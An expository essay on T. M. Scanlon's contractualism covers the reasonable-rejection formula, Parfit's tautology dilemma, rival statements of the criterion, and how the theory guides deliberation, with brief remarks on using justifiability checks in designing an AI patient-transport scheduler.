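# Contractualism as an account of wrongness and as a check on AI decisions

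## Scanlon's contractualism and the different jobs of a moral theory

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in a 1982 essay and developed in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. It holds that people act wrongly when they act in ways they could not justify to others, and that a justification succeeds only if it rests on principles nobody could reasonably reject. The word can also mean any theory that bases morality on a contract or agreement. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) half regrets the name because it suggests that morality is based on people's agreement, real or imagined. He thinks it is based on facts about the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles.

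The theory does not cover everything that people call morality. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) recalls that by the time of his 1998 book he had noticed moral faults that his account leaves out, such as neglecting one's own talents. He therefore offered it as an account only of what people owe to one another.

Some AI researchers have drawn on contractualism to propose that AI systems consider what each person affected by a decision could accept. This proposal shares a vocabulary with Scanlon's theory, but it concerns how a machine should reason, whereas Scanlon makes a claim about what wrongness is. Evidence against one need not be evidence against the other.

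### The formula and its parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes Scanlon's 1998 formula in full. In plainer words, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for regulating conduct that no one seeking a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement" could reasonably reject.

Scanlon describes principles as "general conclusions about the status of various kinds of reasons for action", a description Everson points to in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, rather than as rules like "don't lie". A principle about lying would settle, for instance, whether sparing someone embarrassment is a good enough reason to deceive them. Scanlon judges principles rather than single acts because people have reason to care about more than the effects of single acts. One act of pollution may cost each neighbour a few pence, while a general permission to pollute costs each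 of them a great deal. People also want assurance. A householder has reason to want strangers to stay out of the house, and also to want to be confident that they will.

In Scanlon's formula, rejecting a principle is reasonable when someone has sufficient reason to refuse it, even after taking into account other people's reasons for wanting it. Scanlon carries this idea over from beliefs, which are reasonable when a person has sufficient reason to hold them, given the information available. "Reasonable" is not a term of moral praise here. Scanlon also asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they actually accept. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, explains that some people think so little of their own interests that they put up with bad treatment, so a test of actual acceptance would make it right to treat them badly. Scanlon's test avoids this because these people could reasonably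 object, even if they never do.

An objection to a principle counts only if the reasons behind it are personal and generic. Personal reasons come from how the principle would affect the objector's own life, so nobody may object on behalf of a group or on the ground that the world would contain less happiness. Nor may anyone object that the act is wrong, since wrongness is what the theory is supposed to explain. Generic reasons are those that anyone in the same position would have, whatever their individual tastes. Suikkanen's examples are bodily harm, being unable to rely on other people's assurances, and lacking control over one's own body.

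Loss of well-being is only one reason to reject a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a principle that assigns burdens by race. Its victims have an objection they wouldn't have to a random principle that imposed equal burdens, because the racial principle fails to respect their status as persons.

### An example with two people

Suppose Ruth tells her neighbour Colin that she will drive him to a hospital appointment on Thursday at eight. Colin cancels his taxi. On Thursday Ruth wakes up tired and would rather stay in bed. Would it be wrong for her to stay there?

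A lax principle would permit people to drop an assurance whenever keeping it has become inconvenient. A strict one would require them to keep it unless the other person releases them or something much more serious comes up. Anyone in Colin's position would be unable to plan around what others have told them if the lax principle applied. The strict principle would occasionally cause people in Ruth's position to lose some sleep, and they could avoid even that by not making the offer. Because Colin's objection is much stronger, he can reasonably reject the lax principle, while Ruth cannot reasonably reject the strict one. It is therefore wrong for her to stay in bed.

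The comparison includes what it is like to live under a principle, as well as what happens on Thursday. Colin might find another taxi and lose very little, but he could still object to the lax principle because under it he couldn't rely on assurances in general. Neither could Ruth, who will sometimes need a lift herself.

Suppose that Ruth, on her way to the car, finds another neighbour collapsed on the path. In his discussion of promises, Scanlon argues that the person in need could reasonably reject a principle with no exception for cases like this. A principle that released people from an assurance whenever a third party stood to gain slightly more from their breaking it could also be reasonably rejected, since assurances would then mean nothing. The defensible principle lies somewhere between these two, and Scanlon doubts that anyone can state in the abstract how serious the need must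 be. Someone has to judge, taking into account how far each possible exception would weaken everybody's ability to rely on a promise.

With more people, on Suikkanen's reconstruction of the 1998 book, we find the person with the strongest objection to each candidate principle, and then compare these objections in pairs. We choose the principle whose strongest objection is weakest. If *c*(*i*, *P*) is the strength of person *i*'s objection to principle *P*, we choose the *P* for which the largest *c*(*i*, *P*) is smallest. This formula is more precise than Scanlon's view. He thinks we have no clear idea of a reason's strength apart from judgements about whether it is sufficient in some context, and he has since given up the strict one-against-one comparison.

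A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, would instead add up everyone's gains and losses. Welfare matters to Scanlon too, but for a different reason. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, traces the difference to Scanlon's 1982 essay, where a person's well-being counts because that person could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave it no weight.

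Two other theories also appeal to agreement and are easy to confuse with Scanlon's. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, whose best-known modern representative is David Gauthier, morality consists of the terms on which self-interested people would find it advantageous to cooperate. On this view, Ruth has reason to care about Colin's objection if he can help or harm her, whereas Scanlon requires her to take it into account even if he can do neither. John Rawls wanted principles of justice for a whole society, and imagined people choosing them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Since each chooser might end up as anyone, self-interest leads them to choose impartially. In Scanlon's theory, people know who they are. Ruth knows she is the one with the car, and she considers Colin because she wants to be able to justify herself to him.

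### Four jobs

A moral theory can do at least four jobs, so someone who accepts everything so far might be accepting any of several different claims.

A moral theory can give an account of wrongness, a claim about what it *is* for an act to be wrong. This was Scanlon's main aim. He says a complete and consistent list of wrong acts would be worth having, but it might only record what a society has taught its members to avoid. The list would not explain why anyone should let it determine what they do.

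A theory can also supply a criterion of wrongness, a condition that all and only wrong acts meet, whether or not anyone uses it. A criterion can be accurate and explain nothing. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, which Scanlon discusses in *Morality and Responsibility*, Socrates asks whether acts are pious because they please the gods, or please the gods because they are pious. If the gods make no mistakes, the acts that please them are exactly the pious ones on either answer. But if the gods are pleased because the acts are already pious, their pleasure does not explain what piety is.

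A decision procedure is a set of steps that an agent follows to decide what to do. A justifiability check is more limited. It tests whether each affected person could accept a principle permitting an action that someone has already proposed on other grounds.

### The quarrel over utilitarianism

The distinction between criterion and procedure owes much to a dispute about utilitarianism. Critics objected that people who try to apply the theory to real situations run into practical difficulties and even paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such arguments fail because they confuse an account of the characteristics that make acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A right-making characteristic is a little more than a criterion, since it also explains why the act is right. On this reply, a utilitarian can say that the best act is the one that maximises welfare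 and still advise people not to calculate welfare.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, developed this point for consequentialism, the wider family of views that judge acts by the good they bring about. Under *subjective* consequentialism, people facing a choice should always try to determine which available act would most promote the good, and then do it. *Objective* consequentialism is only a view about which act is right, namely the one that would in fact most promote the good, however the agent chose it. Someone can hold the objective view and reject the subjective one. Railton describes a timid employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, and a husband, Juan, whose marriage is good partly because he does not assess how much good each kindness to his wife does for the world.

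Railton's plainest case is an emergency, in which a man on a bridge sees a swimmer in trouble. If he stops to estimate the consequences of each thing he might do, the swimmer drowns, so consequentialism fails as a decision procedure. It does not fail as a criterion, because the delay was a mistake by that same standard. The man would do better with a settled habit of helping at once, though it will sometimes lead him to jump in when throwing a rope would have been safer. Railton accepts that an act can come from the best disposition a person could have and still be wrong.

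The converse is possible too. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not reason as Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase their own theory from human memory. He thinks this would not affect whether consequentialism is true, because what makes a moral theory true is separate from whether people should accept it in given circumstances.

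The separation has since become a standard option. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, discusses it under the heading of indirect utilitarianism, and Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. But a criterion without a procedure provides no guidance until someone finds out which ways of thinking lead people to meet it, and Railton himself calls that a difficult empirical question. Some philosophers also object that a moral theory must be one that people could openly recognise and teach without violating it. Railton answers that this demand begs the question, because it exempts the act of teaching a theory from being judged by its consequences.

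That answer suits a consequentialist better than it suits Scanlon. His principles are claims about which considerations are good enough reasons for acting, and whether someone can reject a principle depends partly on what would happen if people generally reasoned as it directs. So contractualism is partly about deliberation from the start. That doesn't mean Ruth must run through Colin's objections on Thursday morning. She probably only needs to think, "I said I would."

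### Two choices for a designer

Ruth gets most of her habits of thought from her upbringing, and other people judge what she does by standards she did not pick. The developers of an AI system, by contrast, choose both the standard they will judge its behaviour by and, to a large extent, how it reasons.

A hospital might want a system to allocate places on its patient transport. The developers could judge each schedule by a contractualist standard, asking whether any patient left waiting has a stronger objection to the principle behind it than anyone would have to the alternatives. With that standard, they could still have the system follow a fixed priority list, because staff can predict and inspect a list. Or they could have the system write out every patient's likely objections before it decides, while scoring it on average waiting time. Its reasoning would then look contractualist, but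 if the developers trained it on that score, they would be rewarding it for shorter average waits. They could also leave the scheduling method alone and add a check that flags any schedule that some patient could not be expected to accept.

These arrangements can fail separately. If the system guesses badly at what patients would object to, we have reason to distrust the written-out reasoning, and probably the check as well, but not to think Scanlon is mistaken about what wrongness is. The check might also keep catching bad schedules even if philosophers refuted Scanlon's account.

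Railton's reasons for not deliberating are also mostly about human beings. A scheduling system does not lose its nerve, and it may have time to compare objections when a man on a bridge has none. But it can still be biased or misinformed about the people concerned. It might do best by reasoning in Scanlon's terms, by following rules, or by combining the two. Which of these works best is an empirical question of the kind Railton described, and the answer may be different for a machine than for Ruth.

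## What Scanlon says wrongness is, and what he later withdrew

In 1998 Scanlon offered an account of what wrong acts have in common. He claimed that for an act to be wrong is for it to be unjustifiable to others, because principles that nobody could reasonably reject rule it out. If Ruth stays in bed, a neighbour asked what was wrong with that will probably say that Colin had cancelled his taxi because of her. The neighbour would say something quite different about a man who humiliates a waiter, or a woman who reads her brother's letters, yet would call all three acts wrong and seems to mean the same thing by the word each time. On Scanlon's account, features such as cruelty and deceit make an act unjustifiable, and its wrongness is the fact that it is unjustifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this wrongness as a "higher order fact" about the act.

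An exchange with the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson shows why Scanlon needed the distinction. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, quotes Thomson as unable to believe that what makes it wrong to torture babies to death for fun is that some system of rules would disallow it. Thomson thought instead that people would agree to forbid such torture because it is so plainly wrong. Scanlon replied in a footnote that what makes the act wrong is the baby's needless suffering and death. Those features also make it reasonable to reject any principle that allows the act, and to be wrong, he says, is to be open to that kind of rejection. As Hieronymi points out, he can even agree that someone who held back from torture mainly because it was "wrong" in this sense would be monstrous, since that person would not be responding to the baby.

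So the 1998 claim is an identity claim. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, quotes Scanlon describing it as an account "of the property of moral wrongness itself". It resembles the claim that water is H₂O. If that claim is true, water and H₂O are the same thing, but it doesn't define the word "water", which people used long before they knew any chemistry.

### The questions of content and acceptance

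Scanlon wants more than a condition that fits all the wrong acts because he thinks a moral theory must answer two questions. The question of content is what people are thinking about when they think about right and wrong. The question of acceptance is whether they have sufficient reason to treat moral standards as normally overriding. He wants one answer to both, so that once we see what wrongness is, we also see why it should matter to us.

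In Stepanians and Frauchiger's volume *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), Stepanians recalls that Scanlon's 1982 essay put the question of morality's subject matter first. By 1998 Scanlon started instead from the force of moral judgements as reasons. If he could explain how people reason their way to such judgements, and why those judgements deserve so much weight, he thought "no interesting question would remain" about what sort of facts moral facts are.

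The question of acceptance is wider than the familiar "Why be moral?". In his October 2025 paper, Scanlon calls that question misleading because it draws attention only to the person who has to give something up. Ruth may well wonder why she should lose sleep. But if morality did not require it, Colin would have to accept missing his appointment, and a theory also has to explain why he should accept that.

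One bad answer to the question is that Ruth should keep her word because people who do so do well in life. This sounds like a bribe and has nothing to do with Colin. Another, which follows the early twentieth-century British philosopher H. A. Prichard, is that she should do her duty because it is her duty. That would not help a person who suspects that morality is only a taboo picked up in childhood. Elizabeth Anscombe had a similar suspicion about modern moral philosophy. She argued that the idea of a moral law stopped making sense once philosophers gave up the divine lawgiver. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that words like "ought" and "wrong" have meaning only when interpreted by the principle of utility. Scanlon takes Bentham to mean that only utilitarianism gives people a convincing reason to care about right and wrong. He agrees that the right account of morality's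 content can provide such a reason, but disagrees that utilitarianism is that account.

Scanlon's own answer is that we have good reason to want to live with other people by standards that take everyone's reasons into account. In 1982 he illustrated this with Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must help the victims of famine. Reading it, Scanlon was struck by how much good he could do, and also by a "seemingly distinct thought", that it would be wrong of him not to help. According to Hieronymi, the second thought adds that someone who acts wrongly, besides neglecting another person's interests, denies that person any standing to help set the terms on which they both live.

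She compares wrongdoing with breaches of etiquette. Each rule of etiquette has its own purpose: saying "thank you" expresses gratitude, and answering an invitation promptly helps the host to plan. On one plausible view, every breach also upsets expectations created by convention, and that is the reason to avoid breaches of etiquette as such. This reason may be weaker than the host's inconvenience. Similarly, the reason to avoid wrongdoing as such can exist alongside the particular reasons against cruelty or deceit without replacing them.

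Nicholas Southwood has objected that this answer doesn't go deep enough. Scanlon replies that he does not see how anyone could go deeper, and that claims about reasons are the bedrock, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand". The political philosopher Gerald Gaus also thinks respect requires us to justify moral rules to each person, but in terms of that person's own values. On this view, someone who cares nothing for the needy can block a duty to help them. Scanlon asks in response what has become of respect for the needy. He then grants that a view about what counts as a good answer to the question of acceptance is itself, in a broad sense, a moral view. His answer can therefore clarify the ideal for people who are already drawn to it, but has much less to offer those who aren't.

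This answer also does not establish the identity claim. Someone could agree that being unable to justify an act to others is an excellent reason not to do it, and still think that wrongness is something else.

### Parfit's dilemma

The British philosopher Derek Parfit criticized that gap for years, and returned to it in a 2016 talk a few months before his death. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit starts from a short version of the formula, which says that an act is wrong if and only if some principle that no one could reasonably reject disallows such acts. He then argues as follows.

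1. In this formula the word "wrong" either means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", or it has some other sense.
2. If it means the first, the formula tells us only that acts which such principles disallow are acts which such principles disallow. That is a concealed tautology, and a utilitarian could accept it as readily as Scanlon.
3. If "wrong" has some other sense, it might mean "unjustifiable to others", or "blameworthy", or "such as to give the agent reasons for remorse and other people reasons for indignation". Being disallowed by an unrejectable principle is not the same property as these.
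4. So if the formula is to tell us anything, it must say that being disallowed by such a principle *makes* an act wrong in one of the other senses.

Parfit thought this change would make contractualism a better theory. Rejectability would become one of the highest-level properties that make acts wrong, and other wrong-making properties, such as cruelty and deceit, would fall under it.

The second step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that if "wrong" does not mean "disallowed by an unrejectable principle", the formula must be about two properties. "Water" does not mean "H₂O" either, yet the claim that water is H₂O is neither trivial nor a claim that H₂O makes something watery. Scanlon can likewise use "wrong" in its everyday sense and propose a view about which property the word refers to.

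The argument therefore depends mainly on its third step, which is more convincing for some of Parfit's candidates than for others. Being blameworthy does seem different from being ruled out by certain principles, since a person can do something impermissible by accident and deserve no blame. But it is hard to see how being unjustifiable to others differs from being ruled out by those principles. Parfit lists "unjustifiable to others" among the other senses, but his examples of plainly different properties are blameworthiness and giving reasons for remorse and indignation. Scanlon's identity claim survives the dilemma if everyday wrongness is closest to unjustifiability, but not if it is closest to blameworthiness.

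The outcome could affect which acts are wrong, because it bears on Scanlon's exclusion of impersonal objections to principles. Parfit allows that Scanlon may exclude such objections by definition while he is describing a sense of "wrong" that he has defined himself. But once Scanlon claims that acts wrong in his sense are thereby wrong in other senses too, he has to argue for the exclusion. An act that unrejectable principles forbid might then be justified because it would stop things from going much worse.

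### What Scanlon said afterwards

In his replies to critics in *On What We Owe to Each Other* (2004), which Parfit quotes, Scanlon wrote that it had been a mistake to present contractualism as telling us which property wrongness is, and that he could drop the claim without affecting anything else he said for the theory. He went further and wrote that the harm an act causes may make it wrong in the contractualist sense, and that its being wrong in that sense makes it morally wrong in the general sense. Parfit had urged this position on him in almost the same words.

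Scanlon revisited the question in his 2007 paper "Wrongness and Reasons: A Re-examination", which he reprinted in his 2025 collection and describes there as a reply to Parfit's objections. According to Hieronymi, the paper discusses what "wrong" means, and its most minimal sense is that something "mustn't be done". She also traces to the paper what Scanlon calls the remorse test, which determines whether two acts are wrong in the same sense by asking what reasons a person would have to feel remorse about each. In *Contractualism as Meta-Ethics*, Cullity and Southwood (2025) say that Scanlon later abandoned the identification of properties but still maintained that he had an "account of wrongness".

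By the time he responded in print to the 2016 talk, in Stepanians and Frauchiger's volume, Scanlon was resisting Parfit's version outright. He wrote that he was still convinced that contractualism describes a distinct sense of moral wrongness, not a property that makes acts wrong in some further sense.

He gives two main arguments. In the first, he notes that when someone asks what made an act wrong, the answer is usually specific, such as that it broke a promise or invaded somebody's privacy. Unjustifiability is far more general, because acts that are wrong for all sorts of reasons share it, and Scanlon thinks this generality suits it to be what wrongness is. But generality does not decide between the two readings, because the highest-level wrong-making property Parfit had in mind would be just as general. A utilitarian might likewise say that every wrong act fails to maximise welfare, and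 that this is what makes it wrong, without saying that it is what wrongness is.

The other argument is better, and it answers the charge of tautology. Scanlon calls his formula an interpretive claim. People already have beliefs about wrongness, often confused ones, and he is proposing the best way to understand what an important class of those beliefs is about and why it matters. This proposal is not a tautology because it could fail. It would fail if many of the clearest wrongs against other people turned out to be easy to justify to them, or if we turned out to have little reason to care about unjustifiability.

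A related objection is harder to answer. Because Scanlon limits his account to what people owe to one another, he may seem to explain only the wrongs that fit it. He replies with the remorse test. The distress someone might properly feel over spoiling a wilderness, when no person or animal suffers, is quite unlike what we should feel after injuring a person or breaking a promise, and Scanlon takes this to show that different values are at stake. The test gives him some support, but remorse for a broken promise is also unlike remorse for an injury, and he counts both as the same kind of wrong. He has to say that the underlying reasons against breaking a promise and injuring someone match, while those against spoiling a wilderness differ. Readers who do not already sort wrongs as he does may not be convinced.

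Parfit also worried that if contractualists and utilitarians each use "wrong" in their own sense, they do not disagree when one calls an act wrong and the other denies it. Scanlon answers that they can still disagree about how to understand the everyday notion of wrongness, and about which standard people have most reason to accept as an authority over their conduct. This seems right, and it shows how far he had moved towards seeing the dispute as mainly about which standard to accept.

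In the October 2025 paper, Scanlon returns to language close to that of 1998, asking for "an account of what it is to be morally right or wrong". He also calls his theory "reductive", by which he means that the principles that settle what is right depend on the reasons individuals have for wanting their lives to go, or not to go, in certain ways. Those reasons are not facts of natural science, and he does not try to reduce them to such facts. Nor is he using the word to restate his old identity claim. He is also less sure of the project than he was, and he opens the paper by suggesting that developing a specific theory of this kind may have been a mistake, though not one he regrets.

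### What is left without the identity claim

These statements do not quite fit together. In 2004 Scanlon said that being wrong in the contractualist sense makes an act wrong in the general sense, but in 2021 he declined to understand the theory that way. The minimal sense from 2007 brings them closer. If calling an act wrong in the general sense means only that it mustn't be done, then unjustifiability could be one of several things that make an act wrong in that sense, along with spoiling a wilderness. It could also be what a particular kind of wrongness consists in. On that reading, Scanlon can still talk in 2025 about what it is to be wrong, as long as he means wrong in the way that concerns what people owe one another. He cannot go back to saying that moral wrongness as such is unjustifiability, because he now recognises other kinds of moral wrong.

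By his own standards, Scanlon has not lost much. He can still say that an act is wrong, in the relevant way, when it is ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject, that people reason well about such wrongs by comparing objections to principles, and that being unable to justify an act to others is a strong reason not to do it. In 1998 he had said that once the last two claims were established, no interesting questions would remain about the nature of moral facts.

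Cullity and Southwood are more troubled by the withdrawal. The identity claim let Scanlon explain very briefly why wrongness is a reason, since learning that an act is wrong just was learning that one could not justify it to the others concerned. Without that claim, he needs some further link between wrongness and unjustifiability. Cullity and Southwood distinguish four kinds of claim that an "account of wrongness" might be making, find problems with three, and rework the fourth into what they consider his best option. They conclude that even this does not show that acts are wrong when *and because* unrejectable principles rule them out.

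In 2001 Adams had reached a milder verdict, that Scanlon had a better claim to have shown how our obligations to one another must be structured than to have explained what right and wrong ultimately are. He added that Scanlon may not think there is anything more to explain. That seems a fair description of the position Scanlon has held since 2004. The position is still substantial, but much of what remains depends on the criterion, so its accuracy matters more.

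### Stating the criterion

The criterion is hard to put into words. McNaughton and Rawling (2003) noticed that Scanlon's wording could mean several things. In *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, a short contribution to a dispute over whether reasonable rejection adds anything to the reasons behind it, they set out five versions, four based on what principles permit and one based on what principles forbid.

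| Version | An act is wrong if and only if … |
|---|---|
| Every | every principle that permits it is reasonably rejectable |
| Every, because | every principle that permits it is reasonably rejectable because it permits it |
| Some | at least one principle permits it and is reasonably rejectable |
| Some, because | at least one principle permits it and is reasonably rejectable because it permits it |
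| Forbidding | at least one principle forbids it and is not reasonably rejectable |

Nobody could reasonably reject a principle that only bans gratuitous torture. But this principle does not forbid murder for hire, so in one sense it permits it. In that sense, at least one principle permitting murder for hire cannot reasonably be rejected, so both of the "every" versions imply that murder for hire is not wrong.

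The plain "some" version has the opposite problem. A principle that permitted telling the truth but banned gratuitous whistling would be absurdly strict, and people could reasonably reject it. On this version, telling the truth would therefore be wrong, because at least one rejectable principle permits it.

Adding "because it permits it" to the "some" version removes both problems. People would reject the ban on whistling because it is too strict about whistling, not because it permits truthfulness. The principle "murder for hire is acceptable" can be reasonably rejected because it permits murder for hire. McNaughton and Rawling suggest that this may be the version Scanlon intends, though they prefer the forbidding version because it is easier to work with.

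Their repair depends on describing acts in enough detail. The lax principle in Ruth's case permits people to drop an assurance whenever keeping it is inconvenient, and Colin can reasonably reject it for that reason. If we describe what Ruth does only as "dropping an assurance", her act counts as wrong even when she stops to help the neighbour who has collapsed on the path. We have to describe it as dropping an assurance in order to help someone in serious need. The lax principle permits that too, but nobody would reject it for permitting that.

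Scanlon has since chosen one of the versions they rejected. In a footnote to his 2021 response, which Stepanians and Frauchiger print, he says he would prefer a version on which an act is wrong if and only if every principle permitting acts of that kind is open to reasonable rejection "for that reason". This is "every, because", and the ban on torture appears to refute it. It can survive if "permits" means more than "does not forbid". Scanlon's principles are claims about reasons, and a principle about torture makes no claim about whether a fee is a good enough reason to kill, so in this stricter sense it does not permit murder for hire. Any principle on which a fee is a good enough reason to kill could reasonably be rejected on that ground. The criterion then gives the right verdict, but only by relying on a definition of "permits" that the formula does not contain.

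The forbidding version has its own difficulty when more than one arrangement would be acceptable. In a country with no rule of the road, a principle that everyone should keep left would work well, and so would one that everyone should keep right. If neither can reasonably be rejected, then one unrejectable principle forbids driving on the right and another forbids driving on the left, so the forbidding version implies that it is wrong to drive on either side.

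Adams approached this problem through the 1998 formula, which refers to "any set of principles" that no one could reasonably reject. He takes each set to be complete, since no single principle covers every consideration that might bear on an act. If two complete sets are both reasonable, and adopting one means rejecting the other, then people can reasonably reject each of them. No unrejectable set remains, so no act counts as wrong under the formula. His remedy is to read "reject" as "refuse to treat as an acceptable basis for justifying a person's conduct". A driver who keeps left can still admit that keeping right would be a perfectly good rule for a country to have. Several sets can then be unrejectable at once, and an act is wrong if all of them disallow it.

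With "all" in the criterion, every act would be wrong if no set passed the test, because there would be no passing set that allowed it. So the criterion also has to require that at least one set passes. Adams leaves open whether the sets that pass would agree on enough prohibitions to cover what we ordinarily think of as wrong.

Scanlon has a principle that helps, at least with the road. When people need some practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want, and they have widely accepted one that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome, it is wrong not to comply with it. If every acceptable set of principles includes this one, then every such set forbids driving on the right in a country that has settled on the left. No set has to forbid driving on either side before the country has settled.

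## What the account asks of a person deciding what to do

Contractualism offers some guidance on deciding what to do, though people often call it a standard of wrongness and not a decision procedure. One reason is that people making ordinary choices, such as a driver keeping left, do not first compare complete sets of moral principles. Scanlon offers nothing that a person could apply mechanically, but he does describe how to think through a doubtful case, and he judges principles partly by how they would lead people to think.

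### What Scanlon says about deliberation

Under the Rescue Principle in Scanlon's 1998 book, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when this would take only a slight or moderate sacrifice. The principle doesn't specify how dire the plight must be, or how large a sacrifice is still moderate. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, points out that Scanlon deliberately leaves such comparisons to practical judgement, and thinks nobody can set standards for them in advance.

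Scanlon makes the point more generally in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, a two-part paper with Dancy. Anyone who understands the prohibition on killing can see that self-defence is an exception. But a written formula covering every such exception would need phrases like "sufficiently important", and applying those takes moral judgement. In the October 2025 paper, Scanlon calls such principles schemas, a term he takes from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace. A schema picks out a kind of case and the people it affects, and identifies a consideration that normally settles what to do. It also identifies the kind of reason that could justify an exception, but doesn't specify when such a reason is strong enough.

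This is good evidence that contractualism is not an algorithm, but it is no evidence that Scanlon has nothing to offer a person deciding what to do. Scanlon writes in his 1998 book, in a line Everson quotes, that the search for principles that other people could not reasonably reject gives our moral thinking its structure. Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, quotes another passage to attack it. There Scanlon likens moral thinking to thinking about the law, because both involve asking how we have reason to want people "to go about deciding what to do".

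In the 2025 paper, Scanlon requires a convincing account of morality to give a plausible and informative picture of how we think when we are unsure what morality requires. A theory could do this by describing how people usually think, without recommending it. But in *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon (2003) calls an important part of ethical thinking "unified in method", meaning that there is a way people can and should reach moral conclusions.

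Suikkanen therefore has good grounds for writing that contractualism "provides a way of deliberating". In his book *Contractualism*, he goes further and proposes that we accept ethical theories according to how much their ways of thinking help with new problems. If he is right, a contractualism that didn't help people deliberate would be a worse theory, not just a less convenient one.

The paper by Scanlon and Dancy describes the method most clearly. We begin with a rough requirement that we believe nobody could reasonably reject. When something unexpected comes up, we go back to the reasons behind the requirement and ask whether it must allow an exception to remain unrejectable. These steps lead to a verdict, so contractualism does contain a decision procedure, though one step requires a judgement that no rule can replace. Scanlon means the procedure for new and difficult cases, so Ruth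 doesn't need it on most Thursdays.

A person in doubt also doesn't have to reopen the whole of morality. Scanlon wrote in 1998 that in assessing one principle we must hold many others fixed, although we may question those on another occasion. Suikkanen, in *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, argues that we should compare whole moral codes instead. Assessing principles one at a time is unnecessary if it leads to the same code, and if it leads to a different code, that code is not the one open to the weakest objections. This is a good argument about the criterion of wrongness, and it fits Adams's view that each set of principles in the 1998 formula must be complete. But it is useless as advice, because Ruth cannot compare complete moral codes. So even a contractualist who defines wrongness by comparing whole codes may need a more modest comparison when deciding what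 to do.

### A promise, step by step

Scanlon's fullest example of the method concerns promises. Ruth's offer of a lift meets the conditions of the principle he starts from. She has assured Colin that she will drive him unless he releases her, and she has good reason to believe that he wants this assurance and may rely on it. As far as she can tell, driving him is permissible. Under the principle, her assurance is then normally a conclusive reason to drive him.

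The word "normally" allows an exception for the neighbour who has collapsed on the path, because he could reasonably reject a principle without one.

The opposite extreme, that an assurance lapses whenever a third party stands to gain slightly more, also fails. Suppose Ruth has offered to drive Colin to the hospital, and a colleague wants a lift to the airport slightly more than Colin wants his. If that released Ruth from her offer, she would have assured Colin only that she would drive him if nobody else had a better use for the car.

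A principle between these two releases Ruth from her promise when breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need. This is still a schema, so Ruth has to judge whether the need is serious enough. She cannot do that just by comparing the neighbour's gain with Colin's loss, because each exception also makes promises somewhat less reliable for everyone.

Exceptions for equally serious needs can differ greatly in how much they weaken assurances. People seldom find a neighbour collapsed on the path, so an exception for such emergencies leaves assurances almost as reliable as before. But suppose Ruth could spend the morning driving for a food bank, and some families will go hungry if she doesn't. Families go hungry every morning, so an exception for them would release almost anyone from almost any promise.

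Scanlon expects the complaint that he is only restating what we already think about promises. He answers that he is explaining, in terms of people's reasons, why we should think it. The food bank case supports him, because someone who knew only that a serious need can override a promise would not see why that case differs from the emergency. Other cases remain hard, such as whether a person may break a promise to someone on their deathbed for the sake of some important good. That depends on how much reason people have to want promises that bind even then. Scanlon admits that the answer may not be clear, and he thinks this is why the question seems difficult. Critics treat such gaps as a fault in the theory.

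### Ross's weighing of duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross would have described Ruth's morning differently. He would have called keeping her promise a *prima facie* duty, meaning it would be her actual duty if the act did not also belong to some other morally significant kind. Ruth has a prima facie duty of fidelity to Colin and one of benevolence to the man on the path. To find out what she must do, she judges which duty is "more incumbent".

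Scanlon acknowledges that his schemas resemble Ross's prima facie duties, since both leave open whether something else matters more. He disagrees with Ross about how to reach a conclusion from there. On Scanlon's view, Ruth works out which exceptions the principle about assurances needs so that nobody has sufficient reason to reject it, rather than comparing the strength of two duties. The reasons for and against an exception include those of people who are nowhere near the path.

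The difference is clearest when the reason for breaking a promise isn't a duty. Suppose that on Wednesday night a firm offers Ruth an interview at eight the next morning for a job she badly needs. Suppose too that Colin's appointment is a routine check he can easily rebook. Ruth has no duty to go to the interview. The British philosopher Bernard Williams complained that moral theorists would have to invent one, because they assume that "only an obligation can beat an obligation".

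In *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon agrees that this would be implausible, but replies that his view does not require it. People who make promises have reason to want an exception for unforeseeable costs that vastly outweigh the other person's interest. Those who receive promises could not reasonably object, and may even welcome the exception, since without it cautious people would promise less. If Ruth had known about the interview when she offered the lift, Colin would have a much stronger complaint.

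Ross could fairly reply that the weight of a duty of fidelity already depends on such details, and Scanlon himself thinks his account fits well with what Ross wrote about promising. Both also leave the last step to judgement. But Scanlon gives the person judging more to go on. If Ruth asks about an exception, she can consider how often such cases arise and whether anyone could have seen this one coming, whereas if she asks which duty is more incumbent, she can only consult her sense of their relative weight.

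### Why it matters how others decide

Scanlon cares about the general effects of principles because people want what John Stuart Mill called security. A householder who wants to be confident that others will stay out of her home needs good reason to believe that her neighbours accept principles that forbid them to enter, or at least limit the reasons for which they may. She is concerned partly with how they make decisions. If a neighbour would let himself in whenever he judged that it would do more good than harm, she has reason to be uneasy even if no such occasion ever arises.

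Scanlon wrote in 1998 that we must assess a principle partly by what would follow if people were "licensed and directed to think" as it requires. Kumar (2005), in his encyclopedia entry *Contractualism*, gives the example of a principle that lets an authority occasionally choose people at random for dangerous medical experiments. Those chosen would suffer physical harm, but the principle would also make everyone's body a kind of public property, which gives even people who are never chosen an objection to it.

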